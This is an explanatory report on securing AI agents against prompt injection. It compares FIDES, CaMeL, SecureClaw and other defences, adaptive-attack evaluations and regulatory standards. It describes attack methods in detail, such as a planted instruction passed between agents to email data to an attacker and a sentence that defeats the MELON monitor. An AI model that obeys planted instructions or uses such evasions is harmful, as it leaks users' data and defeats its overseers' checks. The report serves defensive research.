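Information-flow control labels each piece of data instead of assigning yes-or-no properties to the whole agent. An integrity label records whether the data came from a trusted source, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. When software combines two pieces of data, the result inherits the restrictions of both. For example, if Ana and Ben may read one document and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both. If either document is labeled untrusted, the summary is too.

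Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against a rule. One useful rule lets an agent send a message only if the model based that decision on trusted text. Applied simply, this rule would disable most agents, because once a model has read one stranger's email, its decisions no longer count as trusted.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft design that avoids this problem by hiding untrusted text from the main model. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise the latest three emails and send the summary to a colleague:

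1. The main model calls the email tool. The software stores the emails and gives the model only a name for them, such as "emails_0".
2. The main model asks a second model to summarise "emails_0". The second model has no tools, and the software stores its summary under another name.
3. The main model tells the messaging tool to send the stored summary to the colleague. The software fills in the text, which the main model has never read.

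An instruction hidden in an email reaches only the second model, which cannot send anything. If the main model has to make a decision, it can get a single yes or no from the second model, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A one-word answer leaves an attacker little room for instructions, although the answer may be wrong.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. "Rules only" means an ordinary agent with the same checks on its tool calls but no hidden text.

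| Setting | No protection | Rules only | FIDES |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding the text recovered some of the tasks that the rules would have blocked, except in travel, where the rules blocked little and GPT-4o had trouble working with stored names. A stronger model did better.

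Without protection, 152 injections succeeded. Costa and colleagues report that none succeeded against FIDES, although the benchmark's own scoring counted three. When they reviewed such disagreements, they excluded attacks that the software had blocked, actions that their rules permitted, and attacks that only changed the text of an answer. Their count of zero therefore means that no attack broke their rules. An email could still cause the second model to write an empty summary, which the agent would then send.

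### CaMeL and the fixed plan

CaMeL, another design from 2025, goes further by having the agent finish its plan before it reads any untrusted data. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works. Suppose a worker at the support desk asks the agent to refund the order in a certain ticket if the customer says the item arrived broken:

1. A planning model sees the worker's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the ticket. It writes a short program that fetches the ticket, finds out whether the item was broken, extracts the order number and, if the answer was yes, pays the refund.
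2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. For the steps that require understanding the ticket, it calls a second model that has no tools.
3. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks any rules the company has set, for example that the order must belong to the customer who filed the ticket.

An instruction in the ticket to email out the customer list has no effect, because no line of the program sends an email. The ticket can still affect whether the program pays the refund. In this kind of attack, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call branch steering, an attacker can influence which planned path the program takes but cannot add a new one.

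This protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read job applicants' details from a database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. They planted an instruction in the database, and the first two agents correctly handled it as data. But the coordinator put a summary of the data into its request to the third agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as trusted. That model wrote a program that sent the summary to the right colleague on Slack and also emailed it to the attacker.

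The remedy, called multi-CaMeL, splits each request that one agent sends to another into two parts. One part holds instructions and may not contain anything that came from a tool. The other holds data, which the receiving agent's planning model cannot see.

Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and tried 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Without CaMeL, results varied widely by model, with 36.1% of attacks succeeding against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5. The attacks were not designed for GPT-5.5, however, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that it is immune.

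The low rates come from tests of CaMeL without its optional rules about data. They therefore result from fixing the plan, and do not show how well the rules would stop an attacker who fed false values into a legitimate plan.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, using CaMeL in each agent reduced the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. Stronger models seem better at writing a program for data they have not seen, but Peters-Gill and colleagues still had to add a description of each tool's output format to help them.

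Other tests found a larger drop in completed tasks. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped every AgentDojo attack on three newer models but cut the average share of completed tasks from 71.5% to 41.0%.

The worst result is in *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), where CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of the four models tested. Every task requires the agent to change its plan after seeing something new, such as a shopping site that asks the user to log in with a code sent by email. A program written beforehand has no step for fetching the code. *EvoSafeHarness* found the same result with newer models.

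The zero is a fair result for that kind of task but doesn't show how common such tasks are. By Li and colleagues' count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan. A company could estimate its own share of such tasks from past work. If 30% of its tasks need replanning, and CaMeL completes none of those and 41% of the rest, CaMeL will complete 0.7 × 41% ≈ 29% overall. The loss would be much smaller for a firm that pays standard invoices than for one that books complicated trips.

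Some of the less favourable figures come from people who propose competing designs and may have put less effort into making CaMeL work well. Results also depend on the model. According to figures that *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes from CaMeL's original evaluation, CaMeL completed 1.4% of AgentDojo's travel tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 74.3% with OpenAI's o4-mini.

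### Designs that let the agent replan

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby and colleagues, 2026) describes permanently dividing an agent into a planning model and a reading model as a rigid design choice. Newer systems try to let the model plan as it goes, restricting only its access to secrets and its final actions. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends an invoice to a manager for approval. A gateway stores the invoice and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary with the supplier, amount and due date. When the agent proposes sending the invoice to the manager, software outside the agent checks the complete proposal and approves only that exact action. If a manipulated agent then changes the recipient, the approval no longer matches and the email is not sent.

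Ma and Schmid tested their system, SecureClaw, on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Without protection, the agent completed 68 of the 97 ordinary tasks, and 198 of 629 attacks succeeded. With SecureClaw, it completed 59 tasks, and 4 attacks succeeded. SecureClaw's summaries are a deliberate compromise that gives the agent enough information to plan with but reveals part of the protected data and may let an attacker insert some text into them.

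Odersky and colleagues instead make the agent write its actions as a program in the language Scala. Before the program runs, a compiler checks that it uses only the permissions it has received. Secret data comes in a sealed wrapper. The program can process the data inside, but the compiler rejects any code that would print it or send it out.

With the wrapper, no secret appeared in the agent's output in 131 trials with each of two models. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and the open-weight model MiniMax M2.5 in 11. Both agents also completed more of the legitimate tasks with the wrapper than without it. On AgentDojo, the system did far better than CaMeL on travel tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro but worse on office tasks with o4-mini, where it completed 52.9% and CaMeL completed 81.4%.

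The compiler cannot check programs written in other languages. If an agent may start other programs, the protection depends on which ones it is allowed to start.

### Comparison with filters and safety training

Filters and safety training are easier to add, because the agent can keep working as before. A filter is a separate model that looks for injected instructions in what the agent reads. Safety training, as in Meta's SecAlign-70B, changes the agent's own model. Li and colleagues compared both approaches with system designs on their replanning tasks. Every row below except the last uses GPT-4o.

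| Protection | Type | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text in the prompt | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard2 | Filter | 60.0% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Progent | Permissions that change during the task | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Initial plan that a checker can revise | 30.0% | 0.8% |
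| CaMeL | Fixed plan | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SecAlign-70B | Safety training | 55.0% | 9.0% |

The filters either missed most attacks or blocked nearly everything. Li and colleagues put helpful instructions in the web pages and emails, such as a request to log in before paying, and the stricter filters could not distinguish these from attacks. PromptGuard2 let the agent work normally until it detected an attack, then discarded the whole web page or email, including the information the agent needed. Under attack, the agent's share of completed tasks fell to 20.8%.

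Progent's result shows that least privilege is hard to automate. Progent adjusts the agent's permissions as the task proceeds, but when there were more than 30 tools, its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost every useful one. It is easier for a person to set permissions for one well-understood job, such as refunds.

SecAlign-70B has the best balance in the table, and Li and colleagues conclude that training may be the more practical defence. However, their comparison favours training because they used a single well-known attack wording without adapting it to each defence. They describe their attacks as relatively weak against the latest models. A better-worded attack could succeed more often against a trained model or a filter, but it could not add a step to CaMeL's program.

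A well-trained model may be enough for an agent that can do little harm. If one successful attack in a thousand would be a disaster, as with an agent that can move a company's money, engineers need a limit that does not depend on the model's judgement, even if the agent completes fewer tasks. They can also combine the two, since training reduces the number of attacks that reach the limit, and stronger models lose less usefulness within it.

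### Permitted actions for false reasons

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) reviews several designs that make agents more secure by preventing them from solving arbitrary tasks. However, an agent limited to one narrow task can still perform it for the wrong person or the wrong reason.

Suppose a customer falsely tells the support desk that a parcel never arrived. The agent looks up the order, confirms that it belongs to the customer, and refunds the right amount to the right account. Least privilege allows the payment because refunds are the agent's job, and CaMeL allows it because the plan includes a refund. The labels correctly mark the ticket as untrusted, but the company has to let untrusted tickets influence refund decisions or it could never refund anyone. A worker asked to approve the request would see nothing unusual.

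Ma and Schmid describe this kind of remaining failure as an action that the policy allows but that involves the wrong person or object. This can happen when the rules are too coarse. Odersky and colleagues likewise promise safe operations, not correct results. In their only recorded failure on AgentDojo, an attacker had written a hotel review that recommended a different hotel. The agent booked the hotel the user wanted but repeated the review in its answer. Odersky and colleagues attribute the failure to the benchmark's crude scoring, because the user was entitled to see public reviews, but the user might still have followed the attacker's recommendation.

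Fraud of this kind existed before AI, and the remedies are similar. The company can check the customer's claim against a source the customer does not control, such as the carrier's delivery record. It can also cap the refunds the agent may pay out. If the cap is $500 a day and a worker reviews the refunds once a week, a fraudster can take up to $3,500 before anyone looks. Daily reviews would reduce that to $500. However, an attacker could use up the cap every morning and leave honest customers waiting for a worker.

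## Testing and certifying a system against attackers

A company that has restricted its agent's permissions and capped its refunds still has to find out whether those limits work, and may also have to convince a customer or a regulator that they do. Passing a test is weaker evidence of protection against attackers than against accidents, because an attacker will look for inputs the testers did not try, continue after each failure, and reuse whatever works.

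### One attempt and a hundred

Suppose a single injection attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99^n,

which is about 10% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. A success rate for single attempts therefore means little until someone estimates how many attempts an attacker can afford.

Attempts are rarely independent, however, because some tasks are harder to attack than others. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. The last column shows the figures expected if attempts were independent.

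| Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

Persistence helped the attacker a great deal, but less than the formula predicts.

If 299 independent attacks on a system all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, but only for attacks drawn from the same source. The result does not bound the success rate of a more skilful attacker.

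A short test can also miss a weakness that a longer one would find. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in a chatbot's standing instructions and built a program to extract them. Each round, the program sent ten messages, kept the most successful and rewrote them. After 25 rounds, most of the defences had begun to leak, but none had leaked all three secrets. When the attack continued, a filter on incoming messages failed in round 39. Among the defences that relied on a model, the longest-lasting placed security rules at both ends of the prompt and failed in round 277. The leaks usually stayed small until a sudden breakthrough, so a tester who stopped early would have had little warning.

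Only a filter on the chatbot's output had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks. It blocked any reply that contained text from the chatbot's instructions. But the researchers' scoring program also looked for exact copies of that text, so a reply that spelled a secret backwards could have passed the filter without being counted as a leak. The result supports enforcing rules in ordinary software over relying on a model to follow its instructions, but it does not prove that nothing leaked. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking such defences.

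### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence with a fixed list of attacks written before the defence existed. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and keeps revising the attack to beat it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

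The defences were of four kinds:

- Prompting defences add warnings or marks to the prompt. The team tested Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching (which repeats the user's request after the outside text) and RPO.
- Training defences change the model itself. These were StruQ, Circuit Breakers and Meta's SecAlign-70B.
- Filters look for attacks with a separate model. These were Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor.
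- Secret-knowledge defences rely on a check that the attacker supposedly does not know about. These were Data Sentinel and MELON.

In every automated attack, a program repeatedly proposed candidate attacks, scored the target's responses and revised the best candidates. When the target was an agent, a language model wrote the revisions and a second model rated how close each came to succeeding. The program could query the target up to 800 times in each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The table shows the share of scenarios in which an attack worked. The fixed attack never worked against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence.

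| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% |

Some of the increase comes from repetition, since the fixed attack used one wording and the adaptive attack could try hundreds. But when the adaptive attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it took a median of only 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defence. PIGuard resisted attacks best among the filters, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

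Attackers can evade the defence MELON more easily if they know how it works. MELON runs the agent once as normal and once with only a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON treats the call as the result of planted text. An attacker who knows this can add a sentence telling any system that is summarising the text to ignore the planted instruction. The agent then makes the harmful call only in the normal run, so the two runs no longer match. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the attack succeeded in 76% of scenarios when the attacker didn't know about MELON and 95% when the attacker did.

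The training defences did no better. SecAlign-70B's reported attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2%, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. Li and colleagues' fixed wording had succeeded only 9% of the time, on different tasks, so their result is little guide to how a determined attacker would do. Attacks on Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, succeeded every time.

Nasr and colleagues also offered $20,000 in prizes to people who could beat the defences, and participants succeeded in every challenge. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attacked, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the program had one run. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the program beat the other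 two. A low average success rate for attacks again did not mean a defence was secure. No more than 2.4% of submissions got past MELON on any model, but participants still produced 69 successful attacks against it.

The team left out CaMeL and similar designs because the fixed plans in those designs guarantee that most of the chosen attacks fail. The results are therefore evidence against defences that depend on a model recognising or resisting an attack, but not against limits enforced by ordinary software.

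Asking developers to run their own adaptive tests is only a partial remedy. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 defences for image classifiers and other models, even though the developers of those defences had already tried adaptive attacks. People who have built a defence may stop attacking it too soon, so a buyer should ask who ran the test and how hard they tried to break the defence.

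### The same standard in 2026

The strongest models have improved, but none has passed. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study from November, used 16 attacking agents in eight teams. The agents shared notes, could see each other's best attempts, and had a combined limit of 320 queries per scenario. In each of the 100 scenarios, the attackers had a harmless goal unrelated to the user's request. In one, a user asks to book a tutoring session, and the attackers try to make the user's agent record a particular blood pressure and heart rate.

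| Model under attack | Scenarios broken within 150 queries | Scenarios broken within 320 queries |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |

By contrast, Gemini 3.7 Flash failed only 9.2% of the time within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark of stored attacks. The tests differ in more than the number of attempts, but the lower figure does not establish an upper limit on how often the model fails.

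The attacking agents in the table ran on Gemini 4 Argon. When they ran on the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash instead, they broke none of Argon's scenarios within 150 queries. A tester with only the weaker attacker would have given Argon a perfect score. A product can therefore lose its good result when someone releases a better attacker, even if the product hasn't changed.

These rates may overstate the danger to a finished product. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Gemini's protections outside the model, and a model may be more likely to follow a harmless instruction than one to steal data. They argue, however, that an attacker can combine harmless steps to produce a harmful result. In a smaller test with those protections on, they used GLM-5.3 to attack Gemini 3.6 Flash and succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 queries.

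Newer defences have less convincing evidence behind them:

- *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested PIGuard, MELON and SecAlign on a small model and found adaptive success rates of up to 50%.
- *MINE* (2026), which removes suspicious passages from documents, let through 4.76% of adaptive attacks on one question-answering test and 23.20% on another. Its developers designed the attack themselves.
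- *RAISED* (2026), a training method, claims to resist only fixed attacks. Its developers tried an adaptive attack, but the attacking program never succeeded often enough to learn, and they declined to count its failure as evidence of safety.

Limits enforced outside the model have had little adaptive testing. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls, and found that it cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written with knowledge of Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since they used one small model and one attack template.

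### Testing the system as well as the model

All these tests measure whether a model or agent follows planted text. But the owner of a support desk wants to know whether anyone can steal addresses, and a thief might find it easier to guess a worker's password than to plant text. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) criticises AI red teaming for focusing on the model and neglecting the software around it. Three of its seven authors work at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which also ran the drone wargame in which many attacks involved no AI.

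A review compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on conventional cyber red teaming. All the AI papers described attacks on an AI component, but none reported planning the exercise with the system's owner, scanning the system or exploiting its ordinary software. None of the conventional papers described an attack on an AI component. Published papers may not represent what companies do privately. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), for example, begins with advice to understand what a system can do and where people use it.

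Sinha and colleagues also object that researchers pursue small gains in attack success without asking what harm follows. A jailbreak that extracts instructions anyone could find with a web search may add little to an attacker's abilities. The criticism is fair for testing a product, but a developer still needs model-level tests to compare successive versions of a model. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, also criticize a narrow focus on flaws in individual models.

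A system-level test of the support desk might go like this:

1. The company and the testers agree which losses matter, which attackers to imitate and what is off limits. The testers may file tickets and send phishing emails to staff, for example, but may not copy real customers' records.
2. The testers map every way in, including the staff console, the suppliers' software and the assistant's memory.
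3. They take the easiest route to a loss, whether or not it involves AI.
4. They follow each attack to its result. If the assistant obeys a malicious ticket but the database refuses the query, they record both facts.
5. They check whether staff notice the attack, switch off the assistant and restore the right records.
6. They report what they found, and repeat the attacks with new wording once the company has made repairs.

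The fourth step can change a verdict in either direction. A model that follows instructions in one malicious ticket out of ten may be acceptable if the database never releases another customer's record. But if those records sit behind a default password, they are unprotected even when the model never follows a malicious ticket.

Ready-made tools can narrow a test without anyone noticing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that each tool has a built-in threat model. A tool that plants instructions to steal data will not fully test whether an assistant might destroy files on its own while helping an honest user.

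There is not yet an agreed specification for how thorough such a test must be. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked writing one as the second most cost-effective step in AI security. The report discloses that several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells red teaming and would benefit from such a specification.

### What rules and standards require

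Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, they must include measures against data poisoning, tampered models, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. An AI component that keeps a waterworks' pumps within safe limits would probably count as high-risk, but not an ordinary support desk's assistant.

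These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect in July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure. For AI built into products such as machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association.

Article 15 lists kinds of attack but doesn't specify an attacker tier, a number of attempts or a maximum success rate. The word "appropriate", like a requirement to "resist attack", leaves these undefined, so technical standards or the provider's own risk assessment will have to define them.

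In the United States, NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* gives testers a common vocabulary. It classifies attacks by the kind of AI system, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Testers can use these categories to show which attacks a test plan covers, but the document is voluntary and has no pass mark.

NIST is also writing control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security measures to particular kinds of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, renamed in October 2026 to follow the US government's new term for AI, describes five planned overlays, for language-model assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. So far the project page lists a concept paper and a discussion draft for predictive AI, so a company cannot yet use a finished overlay to specify an agent's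 security.

The car industry has a more complete process. ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers the cybersecurity of a vehicle's electronics from first design to scrapping. For the car whose steering an attacker might hijack, engineers identify the assets, describe how an attack could affect safety, finances, operation or privacy, and trace the possible attack routes. They then rate how feasible each route is. One suggested method uses the five Common Criteria factors, including time and equipment. The engineers decide how to treat each risk, test the result and write an argument that the vehicle is secure enough. The standard does not prescribe particular technologies, so it does not specify how many adversarial patches engineers should try on a vision model.

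### Security cases and model updates

A security case is a written argument that a system is secure against attackers. The equivalent for accidents is called a safety case. Each states a claim, gives reasons to believe it, attaches evidence to each reason and lists the assumptions. This lets readers challenge the reasoning, whereas with a test result alone they have to guess what it proves.

For the support desk, the claim might be that a customer with generic skills cannot obtain another customer's address through the assistant.

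| Reason or assumption | Evidence | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|
| The database releases only the record of the customer who filed the ticket | Code review and tests of the permission check | A new tool gives the assistant another route to the records |
| The model seldom follows planted instructions | Adaptive attacks on this version of the model | The supplier updates the model |
| The attacker has a customer account and public AI tools, but no staff login | A dated review of likely attackers | A more capable public model appears, or a worker's password leaks |

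When programmers change one function in ordinary software, they can compare the old and new code and focus their tests on whatever depends on that function. A model update may change weights throughout the model, and engineers cannot tell from the weights which behaviours have changed. The new version may do better on average but follow instructions in a ticket that the old version ignored, so the results of earlier attack tests may not apply to it.

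The permission check doesn't depend on the model, so the evidence for it stays valid after the update if the assistant's tools and access stay the same. A case that relies mainly on such limits needs less rework than one that relies on the model behaving well. The company can also ask its supplier for a fixed model version, and repeat the adaptive tests before switching to a new one. Changes to the software around the model, such as a new classifier that passes some requests to an older model, need the same testing.

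Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must repeat the conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". That includes a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance. A provider can't easily tell whether a model update affects compliance with Article 15 without attacking the new version.
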